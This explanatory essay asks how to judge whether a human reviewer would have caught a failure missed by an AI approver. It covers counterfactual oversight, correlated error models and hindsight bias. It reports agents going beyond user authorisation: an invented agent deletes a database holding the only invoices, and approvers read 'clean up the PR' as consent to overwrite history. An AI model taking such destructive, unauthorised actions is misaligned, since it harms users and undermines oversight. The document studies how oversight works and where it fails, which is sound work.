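# Judging whether a human reviewer would have caught an AI failure

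## What the question asks and why the answer matters

When an AI system takes over a check that a person used to do and misses a failure, investigators often want to know whether the person would have caught it. This is a form of counterfactual attribution, which means assigning a failure to a cause by asking what would have happened if one thing, in this case the reviewer, had been different. The question comes up wherever AI replaces human review, from software agents that run commands to tools that read medical scans. If a human reviewer would have caught the failure, the fault lies with the AI. If not, human review has the same weakness, and bringing it back would not help.

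In an invented case, a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the company's machines. For a year, an engineer approved or refused each command. The company then gave that job to an automatic approver, a second AI model trained on her verdicts to predict what she would decide. About sixty commands into a session, she asks the agent to clear out old test data. The agent finds a database named "billing-test-old" and issues a command to delete it, which the approver allows. Despite its name, the database held the only copy of last quarter's invoices. Would the engineer have refused the command if she had reviewed it?

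A yes may reflect hindsight bias, because everyone now knows what was in the database, and people who know an outcome tend to overrate how visible the danger was. The case is also realistic. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic made an automatic approver the default for individual and team subscribers to its coding agent in August 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for its agent Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would previously have interrupted the user for permission, and the approver refused 7 of those.

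### The human in the counterfactual loop

In a blog post reproduced on Arbital as *Human in counterfactual loop*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out the idea of an AI that acts on its reviewer's predicted verdict. The copy is undated, but Christiano last edited the blog's index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, on 2 February 2016, so the post probably dates from then or earlier.

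Christiano begins with three familiar arrangements. A system can run with no supervision, do what a human tells it (human in the loop), or act while a human watches and may override it (human on the loop). He adds a fourth, the human in the counterfactual loop.

1. Whenever the system needs feedback on an action, it flips a biased coin. In Christiano's example the coin lands heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 flips.
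2. On heads, the system gives a human the relevant context and asks for a verdict. The verdict may come long after the action.
3. On heads and tails alike, the system predicts the verdict the human would give if the coin landed heads, and it uses that prediction as if the human had really given it.

A system that made a million such decisions would consult its human about ten times. One person could oversee many machines this way, and could spend hours on a decision that the machine made in seconds. These rare consultations give the predictor a real event to forecast and supply it with training data. They also have to be random, for the same reason that some audits are. As the post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains, a learner that cannot foresee which cases will be checked cannot treat them differently from the rest.

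Christiano concludes from this that, given a strong predictor, any failure of the system comes either from the predictor or from a weakness that human oversight would have had too. The system treats a predicted verdict exactly as it would a real one, so if the prediction was right, the human's real verdict would have led to the same action and the same failure. In the invented case, either the approver wrongly predicted the engineer's verdict or the engineer would have approved the deletion herself.

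### Where the split gives out

The argument is logically valid as long as "human oversight" means the same human with the same context, deadline and means of acting on the answer. But investigators usually mean the engineer at her desk last year, and under that comparison several kinds of failure fit poorly into either category.

One is incomplete information. Suppose the approver saw only the text of the command, and the engineer would also have approved it given only that text. The prediction was right, so by Christiano's split human oversight shares the failure. But at her desk the engineer had the terminal open and might have noticed invoices scrolling past. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which oversight failed for reasons largely outside the human's control, including the 2019 Notre Dame fire, where the alarm was an ordinary machine,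 not AI. The alarm sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without an exact location. A guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

A reviewer can also catch a failure too late to prevent harm. In the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but gave the driver no warning until 0.2 seconds before. The driver took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Nobody relying on that warning could have prevented the crash. A driver watching the road might have, but this one had been looking down for about six seconds.

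Or the system may not use the human's verdict, even when the question is genuine, as in some designs that Chiodo and colleagues describe. If the engineer would have refused the deletion but the software would have run it regardless, then the approver's prediction was wrong and the failure would have happened anyway. Christiano lists the communication channel, the human's understanding of the situation and the code that responds to the human's judgment as places where oversight can already fail, and he regards the predictor as a minor addition to them.

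In some cases nobody makes a prediction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent originally asked users by default before modifying files, whereas in auto mode edits inside the project folder go ahead without the approver judging them. A human might have seen a harmful edit of that sort under the original default, but no reviewer sees it in auto mode. In Codex, by contrast, work inside the sandbox, a walled-off area of the machine, needs no approval in either mode, so going back to human approval would change nothing there.

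I think the split is hardest to use as a diagnosis when the reviewer would have caught the failure only with longer thought. Christiano counts the human's ability to deliberate as an advantage, and says it may make the counterfactual human better than the real one. Suppose the engineer would have refused the deletion after an hour's thought but approved it in the four seconds she used to spend. The approver then made a prediction error by the scheme's standard, but did no worse than the review it replaced. A reviewer whom the system consults once in 100,000 decisions may also differ from the everyday one in other ways. The post *Humans get different counterfactuals* warns that methods built on very improbable events carry extra risks, mainly from how people behave when such an event occurs.

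### When the AI does the task itself

Many AI systems do not predict what a reviewer would decide. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that there is a bleed. Suppose a hospital lets such a tool clear scans without a radiologist, and it clears a scan with a bleed. The tool made no prediction about a radiologist's verdict, but one can still ask whether a radiologist would have found the bleed.

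Two broader terms cover both kinds of system. A failure that the AI let through is AI-only if a human reviewer would have caught it, and shared if the reviewer would have let it through too. A prediction error is a special case of an AI-only failure, in which a system built to predict a reviewer's verdict predicted approval where the reviewer would have objected. The approvers from Anthropic and OpenAI judge commands against written policies and the user's apparent intent rather than forecasting one engineer's answer, so they can have AI-only failures but, strictly speaking, no prediction errors.

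An AI and a human reviewer can miss the same problem for different reasons. A scan tool might miss a bleed because of an unusual scanner setting, while the radiologist might miss it because the bleed is tiny.

### Four things to settle before asking

Whether a failure counts as AI-only or shared depends on which reviewer the investigator has in mind, what information, time and other work that reviewer has, and what counts as a catch. An experiment by Anthropic shows how much the choice of reviewer matters. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The approver blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the approver allowed.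 Testers therefore approved 110 of the 116 commands the approver let through, so about 95% of the approver's failures were shared when measured against these testers.

They were testers, though, working in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at stake. An earlier evaluation by Anthropic used 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and the approver missed 17% of them. Anthropic gathered these from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Where an employee refused, we know a human caught the action, so a miss by the approver is an AI-only failure relative to that employee. Anthropic does not report how many of the misses fall in each group. It concedes that the approver is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Reviewers also differ in ways other than care.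 Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024: the overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight.

The question must also specify what information the imagined reviewer has. Anthropic's approver sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Its designers removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the approver into a bad decision. As a result, when the agent names a particular job to cancel, the approver cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the approver may allow a risky action when it lacks context about the user's environment. An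 investigator can give the imagined engineer only what the approver saw, to compare their judgment alone, or everything she would have seen at her desk, to compare the two arrangements as wholes. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can give opposite answers about the same deletion.

Even within the one experiment, the result varied a good deal with time and workload. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the approver's rate stayed flat. The invented engineer was about sixty commands into the session. What people review seems to matter too, since Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

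Finally, to catch a failure, a reviewer must notice it, judge it unacceptable and stop it in time. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it and whether the available interventions work. Each step can fail separately. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognised the danger but wrongly judged the action acceptable. It took a remark such as "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history, which the user had never mentioned. The Uber driver reacted but did not stop the failure in time. Refusing an action does not always stop the failure either, because agents look for another way to proceed. In OpenAI's snapshot, 4 of the 7 refusals led the agent to a safer alternative and 3 led it to stop and ask the user. An engineer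 who refused the deletion and then approved a reworded version two minutes later would not have caught the failure.

Once all four are settled, the question about the invented case can be answered, at least in principle. Would an engineer of her experience have refused the deletion, and kept it from happening in another form, if she saw the command and the terminal output sixty commands into a session, with a few seconds for each? Comparable engineers would not all act the same way, so the answer should be the share of them who would have done both, which is called the catch probability.

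### A human instead of the AI, or in addition to it

"Would a human have caught it?" can also refer to either of two counterfactuals. A human could do the check instead of the AI, or could review what the AI has already passed. A radiologist reading a scan alone might find a bleed, but might miss it if an AI tool had already cleared the scan and they trusted the result.

Anthropic's figures show how much the two can differ. Replacing the approver with the testers would have gained 6 catches and lost 800. Adding the testers to the approver would have raised the total from 937 to 943, if they had behaved the same way knowing that each command had already passed a check, which the experiment did not test. Humans did catch those 6 commands that the AI missed, but that would have been a bad reason to remove the AI.

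### What each answer calls for

The remedy for an AI-only failure is a better AI, which in Christiano's scheme means a better predictor, for instance one with more consultations on the kind of command it misjudged. Shared failures call for better review, whoever carries it out, such as more information, more time, or a rule that nobody may delete a database without a backup. Christiano's research plan covered both. The grant summary in Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) lists the risk of harm from predicting the operator incorrectly and, separately, the problem of helping operators oversee domains too complex for them to reason about unaided.

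Predicting an engineer's verdicts more accurately does not prevent shared failures. A program that perfectly predicted an inattentive engineer would approve whatever she would have approved. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that approved everything would match their verdicts 97% of the time without stopping any commands. If the company in the invented case wrongly blames its approver for a shared failure and puts the engineer back, it should expect to lose another database the same way.

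More information can improve the review even when the judge stays the same. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's approver with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened the approver, mainly by giving it more context about the environment it protects, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The misread consent has been harder to fix. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the approver's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The company still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

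## Theory: what error rates can and cannot say about a failure

The engineer in the invented case never saw the deletion command, so an investigator cannot look up whether she would have refused it. Her past verdicts do not settle the question either. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that a faulty program fails again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur, but a person may approve a command one morning and refuse the same command the next. Evidence can therefore support at most a catch probability for a single incident.

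Courts face a similar problem when they apply the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The standard of proof is often "more probable than not", so the court does not need to be certain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl expressed the but-for question as the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both occurred.

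For AI review, the cause is that an AI did the check instead of a human, and the outcome is that the failure got through. The probability of necessity is the probability that a human would have caught the failure, given that the AI missed it. Across all of an AI's misses, it equals the share that are AI-only. Conditioning on the AI's miss matters because the failures an AI misses may be unusually hard for people too.

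### What two overall error rates allow

Suppose a company tests its AI and its reviewers separately on the same 1,000 invented cases, each containing a failure, and keeps only the totals. The AI misses 50 (5%) and the reviewers miss 170 (17%). The reviewers' 17% rate applies to the AI's 50 misses only if the two are independent, meaning that a human is as likely to miss a case the AI missed as any other case. Under that assumption, reviewers would also have missed 17% of the 50, and the other 83% would be AI-only misses.

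The totals do not support that assumption or any other. All 50 of the AI's misses could be among the reviewers' 170, in which case every one is shared. They could equally all be among the 830 failures that the reviewers caught, in which case none is. The general rule is known as the Fréchet bounds, where *a* is the AI's miss rate and *h* is the human's:

max(0, *a* + *h* − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(*a*, *h*)

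If the AI misses 5% of cases and the human reviewer misses 17%, they could both miss anywhere from 0 to 5% of cases, so the reviewer could miss anywhere from 0 to 100% of the cases the AI misses. Even the lopsided miss rates in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers would have been consistent with any share in that range. The true share could be calculated only because Anthropic had both the AI's and the human's verdict on each command.

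Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000) derived the corresponding limits on the probability of necessity. If the cases that went to the AI are comparable to those that went to humans, the probability is at least (*a* − *h*)/*a*, or zero if that is negative, and at most (1 − *h*)/*a*, or one if that is greater than one. When *a* is 5% and *h* is 17%, the limits are again zero and one. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends this approach to outcomes with more than two grades and gives the same limits as Tian and Pearl when the outcome is yes or no.

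Overall rates are more useful when the AI is much worse than people. If an AI misses 20% of failures and humans miss 5%, humans would catch at least 75% of the failures the AI misses. Tian and Pearl relate this to a rule courts have often used, which holds a defendant responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. When the risk more than doubles and nothing else distorts the comparison, the probability of necessity exceeds one half. The rule is conservative, since the probability can exceed one half without the risk doubling.

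The condition that the cases are comparable is easy to violate. Suppose a hospital sends the harder half of its scans to an AI, which misses 20% of the bleeds in them, and the easier half to radiologists, who miss 2%. If the two sets of scans were comparable, these rates would mean that radiologists would have caught at least 90% of the bleeds the AI missed. Now suppose a trial gives radiologists a random mix of all the scans, and they miss 11% of the bleeds. They must be missing about 20% in the hard half, the same as the AI, so the guaranteed minimum falls from 90% to zero. Tian and Pearl's formulas make this correction by combining ordinary records with experimental results.

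Tian and Pearl also show that the probability can be calculated exactly under a further assumption, which epidemiologists call "no prevention". Here it would mean that the AI never catches a failure that a human would have missed. The company's totals rule that out, because if reviewers missed 170 failures and the AI missed 50, the AI caught at least 120 that the reviewers did not. Narrowing the limits therefore requires more knowledge about the cases, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how even incomplete knowledge of what causes what can help. For review, the most useful thing to know is which cases are difficult.

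### Difficulty and the covariance formula

The mathematics comes from software engineering in the 1980s. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and comparing the outputs. If the programs failed independently, two programs that each failed once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million runs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this was too optimistic. They imagined a large population of programmers and asked, for each possible input, what proportion of their programs would fail on it. That proportion, as a function of the input, is now called the difficulty function. Programs written by two teams that have no contact will still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

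*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) generalised the model to programs written by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. This version suits an AI and a human. For a case *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the probability that the AI misses the failure and *h*(*x*) the probability that a human misses it, which is one minus the probability that the human catches it. The joint miss rate follows in three steps.

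1. Take one case. If the human and the AI judge it without sight of each other's verdicts, the probability that both miss it is *a*(*x*) × *h*(*x*).
2. Average this product over all the cases, weighting each by how often it occurs. The result is the overall probability that both miss.
3. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Therefore:

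P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(human misses) + covariance of difficulty

The product on the right is the rate at which the AI and a human reviewer would both miss a case if their errors were independent. If cases that are hard for the AI also tend to be hard for people, the covariance is positive and both miss the same case more often than that. The covariance is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

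In Eckhardt and Lee's original model, both programs come from the same population, so the covariance becomes the variance of a single difficulty function. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Under either condition the coins are independent. If someone picks the condition at random and does not reveal it, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected from independent coins.

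The difference in the coin example is tiny because the two conditions are so alike. The effect can be far larger with real failures, since most cases may be almost trivial and a few almost impossible. Littlewood and colleagues explain that one program's failure is evidence that the input was difficult, which raises the chance that the other program will fail too. Likewise, an investigator is looking at a case because the AI missed something, so the case is more likely than average to be hard.

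The formula depends on the human judging alone. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied it to a person and a computer looking for cancer in breast X-rays. They suspected that the computer's markings would affect the person's judgment, so they built a second model in which human error depends on what the computer did. The simple formula therefore applies to a human who replaces the AI, but not to one who reviews what the AI has already passed.

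### The 1,000 cases sorted by difficulty

Suppose the company now sorts its 1,000 cases into 900 easy ones and 100 hard ones. Within each group, the AI and the reviewers miss cases independently.

| | Cases | AI misses | Humans miss | Both miss (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 18 (2%) | 90 (10%) | 1.8 |
| Hard | 100 | 32 (32%) | 80 (80%) | 25.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 170 (17%) | 27.4 |

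The overall miss rates are still 5% for the AI and 17% for humans. If their misses were independent across all the cases, humans would be expected to miss 8.5 of the AI's 50 misses, or 17%. The expected number is instead 27.4, or 55%. In the formula, the product of the two rates contributes 0.85% to the joint miss rate of 2.74%, and the covariance contributes the other 1.89%. The overlap is larger than under independence because hard cases make up a tenth of the total but 32 of the AI's 50 misses, and humans usually miss hard cases too.

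A human would therefore have caught about 45% of the failures that the AI missed. This is an average over the table's easy cases, where a human has a 90% chance of catching the failure, and its hard cases, where the chance is 20%. An investigator who applies "more probable than not" and knows only that the AI missed the failure would conclude that a human would probably have missed it too. If the investigator then learns that the case was easy, the conclusion reverses. Finding out what kind of case it was can matter more than measuring either error rate more precisely.

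Sorting cases by difficulty is harder in practice. In the table, all cases within a group are equally difficult by construction, but a real group labelled "hard" would contain some cases that nearly everyone catches and others that nearly everyone misses. Strigini and colleagues warn that this hidden variation can make a person's errors appear to depend on the machine's when both reflect the difficulty of the case. Measuring the difficulty of a single case would require many reviewers to judge it. Littlewood and colleagues make the equivalent point about software, where measuring difficulty would require many independently written programs. They add that results from these models are averages, which a particular pair of programs may not match. A particular engineer may also differ from the average.

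### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

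Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so shared teachers alone do not explain the overlap.

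Some programmers made the same mistakes. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. But programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same tests. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles themselves. That error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

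Supporters of the multi-program technique criticised the experiment, and its designers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misdescribing their work. The original paper is cautious about its scope. The experiment concerned one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. According to Littlewood and colleagues, extra programs were still useful, since groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. The experiment refuted the assumption that one can calculate this benefit by multiplying error rates.

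### Do humans and AI fail independently?

Humans wrote all 27 programs. An AI and a human reviewer might have less in common, since they learn and process information differently. The disagreement is over how much this reduces the covariance.

One way to model shared failure attributes it entirely to common components. In reliability engineering, the beta factor is the proportion of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to AI systems that audit other AI systems. In this model, anything the auditor shares with the system it checks, such as the underlying model or its tools, can make both miss the same fault. If each misses 10% of faults and the beta factor is 0.9, the auditor also misses about 90% of the faults the system misses. Adding more auditors with the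 same components cannot bring the proportion of faults that escape below 9%.

A human shares none of those components with an AI, so on a literal reading the beta factor is zero and the two fail independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander call that zero an assumption of the model, not a fact about reviewers, because people who share no components with the AI can still miss the same hard cases. In the example of 1,000 cases, the reviewers also missed 55% of the cases the AI missed, though they might share no components with it.

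Measurements support the view that people differ from AI models more than the models differ from one another. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to tell real from synthetic images of the kind that might serve as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between two models' correctness was 0.66 to 0.84, but between humans and any one model it was only 0.26 to 0.34. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

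Choosing a model from another developer may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly.

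A weak correlation between humans and AI can still mean that many failures are shared. In the 1,000 cases the correlation between AI misses and human misses is only about 0.23, lower than any of the human-to-model figures for the legal images. A formula in Gorbett and colleagues' paper shows why that is enough:

P(both miss) = *ah* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *h*))

Here *r* is the correlation. Dividing by *a* gives the shared portion of the AI's misses. The effect of *r* on that portion grows as the AI's misses become rarer. At a miss rate of 5%, a correlation of 0.23 raises the shared portion from 17% to 55%. If the AI missed half of all cases, the same correlation would raise it only to about 26%.

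Headline findings that humans and AI make "different mistakes" need the same treatment. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people answered 62.5% of questions about AI safety correctly by plurality vote, and a model answered 65.3% correctly. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so people could sometimes correct the model. But the people were also wrong on about 63% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with the 37.5% expected if their errors were independent of the model's.

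Not every task shows such an overlap. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares specially trained models with the majority view of an expert panel on 89 pitches for management research. The majority was wrong on 20 of the 33 pitches that the models misjudged (61%) and on 58% of all 89. These rates are about as close as they would be if the errors were independent, though 33 errors are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

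People and AI may also look for different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that human reviewers of scientific papers raised an average of nine concerns per paper that no AI system flagged, about matters such as scope and novelty, while AI systems commented more on technical details. This is good evidence that people and AI review differently, but weaker evidence that they catch different failures, because a reviewer's concern can be mistaken or unimportant.

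Part of the case for a positive covariance is that some material, such as an ambiguous instruction or a blurred image, is harder for any reviewer to judge. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point about clinicians and AI facing atypical cases. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Omissions may well be hard for people to notice too, but this experiment compared only AI systems.

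Another reason to expect overlap is that AI models learn largely from what people have written, including their mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites an experiment in which about 40% of the programs that a coding assistant wrote in security-sensitive situations had exploitable flaws, and argues that such models reproduce the insecure habits of the public code they learned from. An engineer who learned from similar code may see the same flaws as normal. Ghanem also reports that two 2026 repetitions of Knight and Leveson's experiment, using AI coding agents, found substantial common failure. However, these repetitions compared AI only with AI, so they do not show how far the agents share human blind spots.

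Asking a model to think differently from people does little to remove the overlap between their errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that human and AI errors on forecasting tasks are positively correlated, strongly on one set of questions and more modestly on another. The researchers tried prompts that told models to predict and correct human errors, argue against the human view, or rely on different information. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation.

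The overlap between people's errors and the model's can differ between kinds of case within a single dataset. Among the AI safety questions, those on deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals, included a relatively large number that people got right and the model got wrong. Those on bias and fairness included a relatively large number that the model got right and people got wrong. A correlation across all the questions would therefore overstate how often people share the model's errors on some topics and understate it on others.

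## Experiments on judging a failure after the outcome is known

When no record matches the case, investigators can ask people who know the work whether the engineer would have refused the deletion. By then, those people usually know that the invoices are gone, which can bias their answers. Psychologists have measured this hindsight bias since the 1970s. In AI review, it can lead people to overestimate the chance that a human would have caught a failure, and to mistake failures a human would also have missed for ones specific to the AI.

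### Fischhoff's three experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff did the founding work. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes how students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence saying that a different one of four possible outcomes had occurred, so the sentence was false for three of them. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

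Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that ending 38%, compared with 21% in the uninformed group. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 24 reported endings in total, and the students who read an ending always rated it more likely than the uninformed group did. The less likely an ending had seemed beforehand, the more reading it multiplied the odds students gave it, which is relevant here because many AI failures that people investigate are surprising.

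Fischhoff concedes that a higher estimate is not always a mistake. Someone who has watched several such wars can reasonably learn from the result of another. Similarly, the loss of the invoices is some evidence that such deletions are dangerous. The other two experiments avoid this problem by asking about the judgment of people who did not know the outcome.

| What informed students estimated | Reported endings rated higher than by uninformed students | Average increase |
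|---|---|---|
| How likely each outcome had been | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| What they would have answered without knowing the ending | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| What other students, who did not know the ending, had answered | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

The last task is the closest to an investigator's. Thinking about other people barely helped, and the answers suggest this is because students guessed what others would say by asking what they themselves would have said. An investigator judging whether a reviewer would have caught a failure may likewise be judging whether they would have caught it themselves.

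The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the relevance of a sentence in the account about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who read no ending rated it 4.3, those who read of a British victory rated it 5.8, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. Students who were told to ignore the British victory still believed they would have seen the sentence's importance. Similarly, everyone now notices "billing" in "billing-test-old", but the engineer had at least as much reason to notice "test" and "old".

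FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but two studies from 2024 and 2025, which also looked at depressive symptoms, failed to reproduce the bias. Meta-analyses support a moderate effect. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which would put the average informed judge above about 65% of uninformed ones. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, an effect of about the same size.

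A moderate bias can still reverse a close call. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If the same held for estimates of whether a reviewer would have caught a failure, an estimate that should be 35% would rise to about 51%, changing "probably not" to "probably". An estimate that should be 10% would rise only to 18%. If the effect is no larger than in these experiments, hindsight bias alone is a poor explanation for a confident "yes" about a failure that nearly every reviewer would have missed.

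### Memory, inevitability, foreseeability and blame

Later researchers divided hindsight bias into parts that can occur separately, one of which is misremembering a forecast. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. The engineer made no forecast about the deletion, but an investigator may well ask how she used to treat such commands, and she could misremember that in the same way.

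The other two parts are the sense that the outcome was inevitable and the sense that someone could have foreseen it. A company with no backups may have been bound to lose data eventually, even if nobody could have predicted from this command that it would happen today. Whether a human reviewer would have caught the failure is a question of foreseeability, so evidence that the failure was inevitable does not answer it. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) gives a legal example. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake that killed about 300 people. The chapter concludes that the court probably credited them with more knowledge than they had. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists.

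Outcome bias affects how good a decision seems, even when the judge has exactly the information the decision-maker had. Baron and Hershey (1988) described a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the stated risk was the same. When asked, they agreed that the outcome should not count. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) replicated the effect in a preregistered study with 692 people.

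Hindsight bias mainly affects one of the three steps in a catch, noticing, which seems easier than it was because the sign of danger now looks obvious. Outcome bias does the same for judging the action unacceptable, because approving the command now looks indefensible. An investigator could correct for hindsight bias and still show outcome bias, by accepting that the engineer might have overlooked the word "billing" but insisting that no competent engineer who saw it would have approved the command.

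### Experts and the severity of the harm

Experienced professionals are also subject to outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 real cases that had ended in injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. Each reviewer, unaware of the study's purpose, saw only one version of a case and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

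Changing the injury in a case from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. These shifts are large for a fact the clinician could not have known at the time, and the raters were the kind of people courts and hospitals call on as experts.

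The anaesthesiologists judged what a colleague did, not whether another clinician would have caught the problem, so an investigator cannot simply subtract the 31 points from a catch probability. The result does suggest that the same approval by an engineer would look worse after the loss of a quarter's invoices than after the loss of a scratch file.

### Seeing it all along

People who say a reviewer would have seen a failure often mean it literally. Harley, Carlsen and Loftus (2004) tested this kind of claim with blurred photographs of celebrities that slowly sharpened. Participants first stopped each picture when they recognised the face. Later, knowing who it was, they either recalled how blurred the picture had been at that point or predicted how blurred it would be when someone else recognised the face. In all three experiments, they overestimated how early an uninformed viewer would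 recognise it.

Harley and colleagues attribute this bias to fluency. Knowing what an image shows makes it easier to process, and the viewer mistakes that ease for a property of the image. Similarly, a radiologist who knows where the bleed is may see a grey patch as a bleed and be unable to see it as nothing again. The bias was larger for faces that had been harder to recognise. If that holds for medical images, investigators will overrate human reviewers most in the cases that reviewers are most likely to miss.

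*Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* describes an experiment even closer to the question about reviewers. Some participants decided whether blurred photographs contained a person. Others saw the same photographs unblurred and estimated what proportion of the first group had said yes. When a photograph did contain a person, that proportion is the catch probability for noticing the person, and the experimenters could check each estimate against the true figure. The second group's bias closely matched earlier data on historical events.

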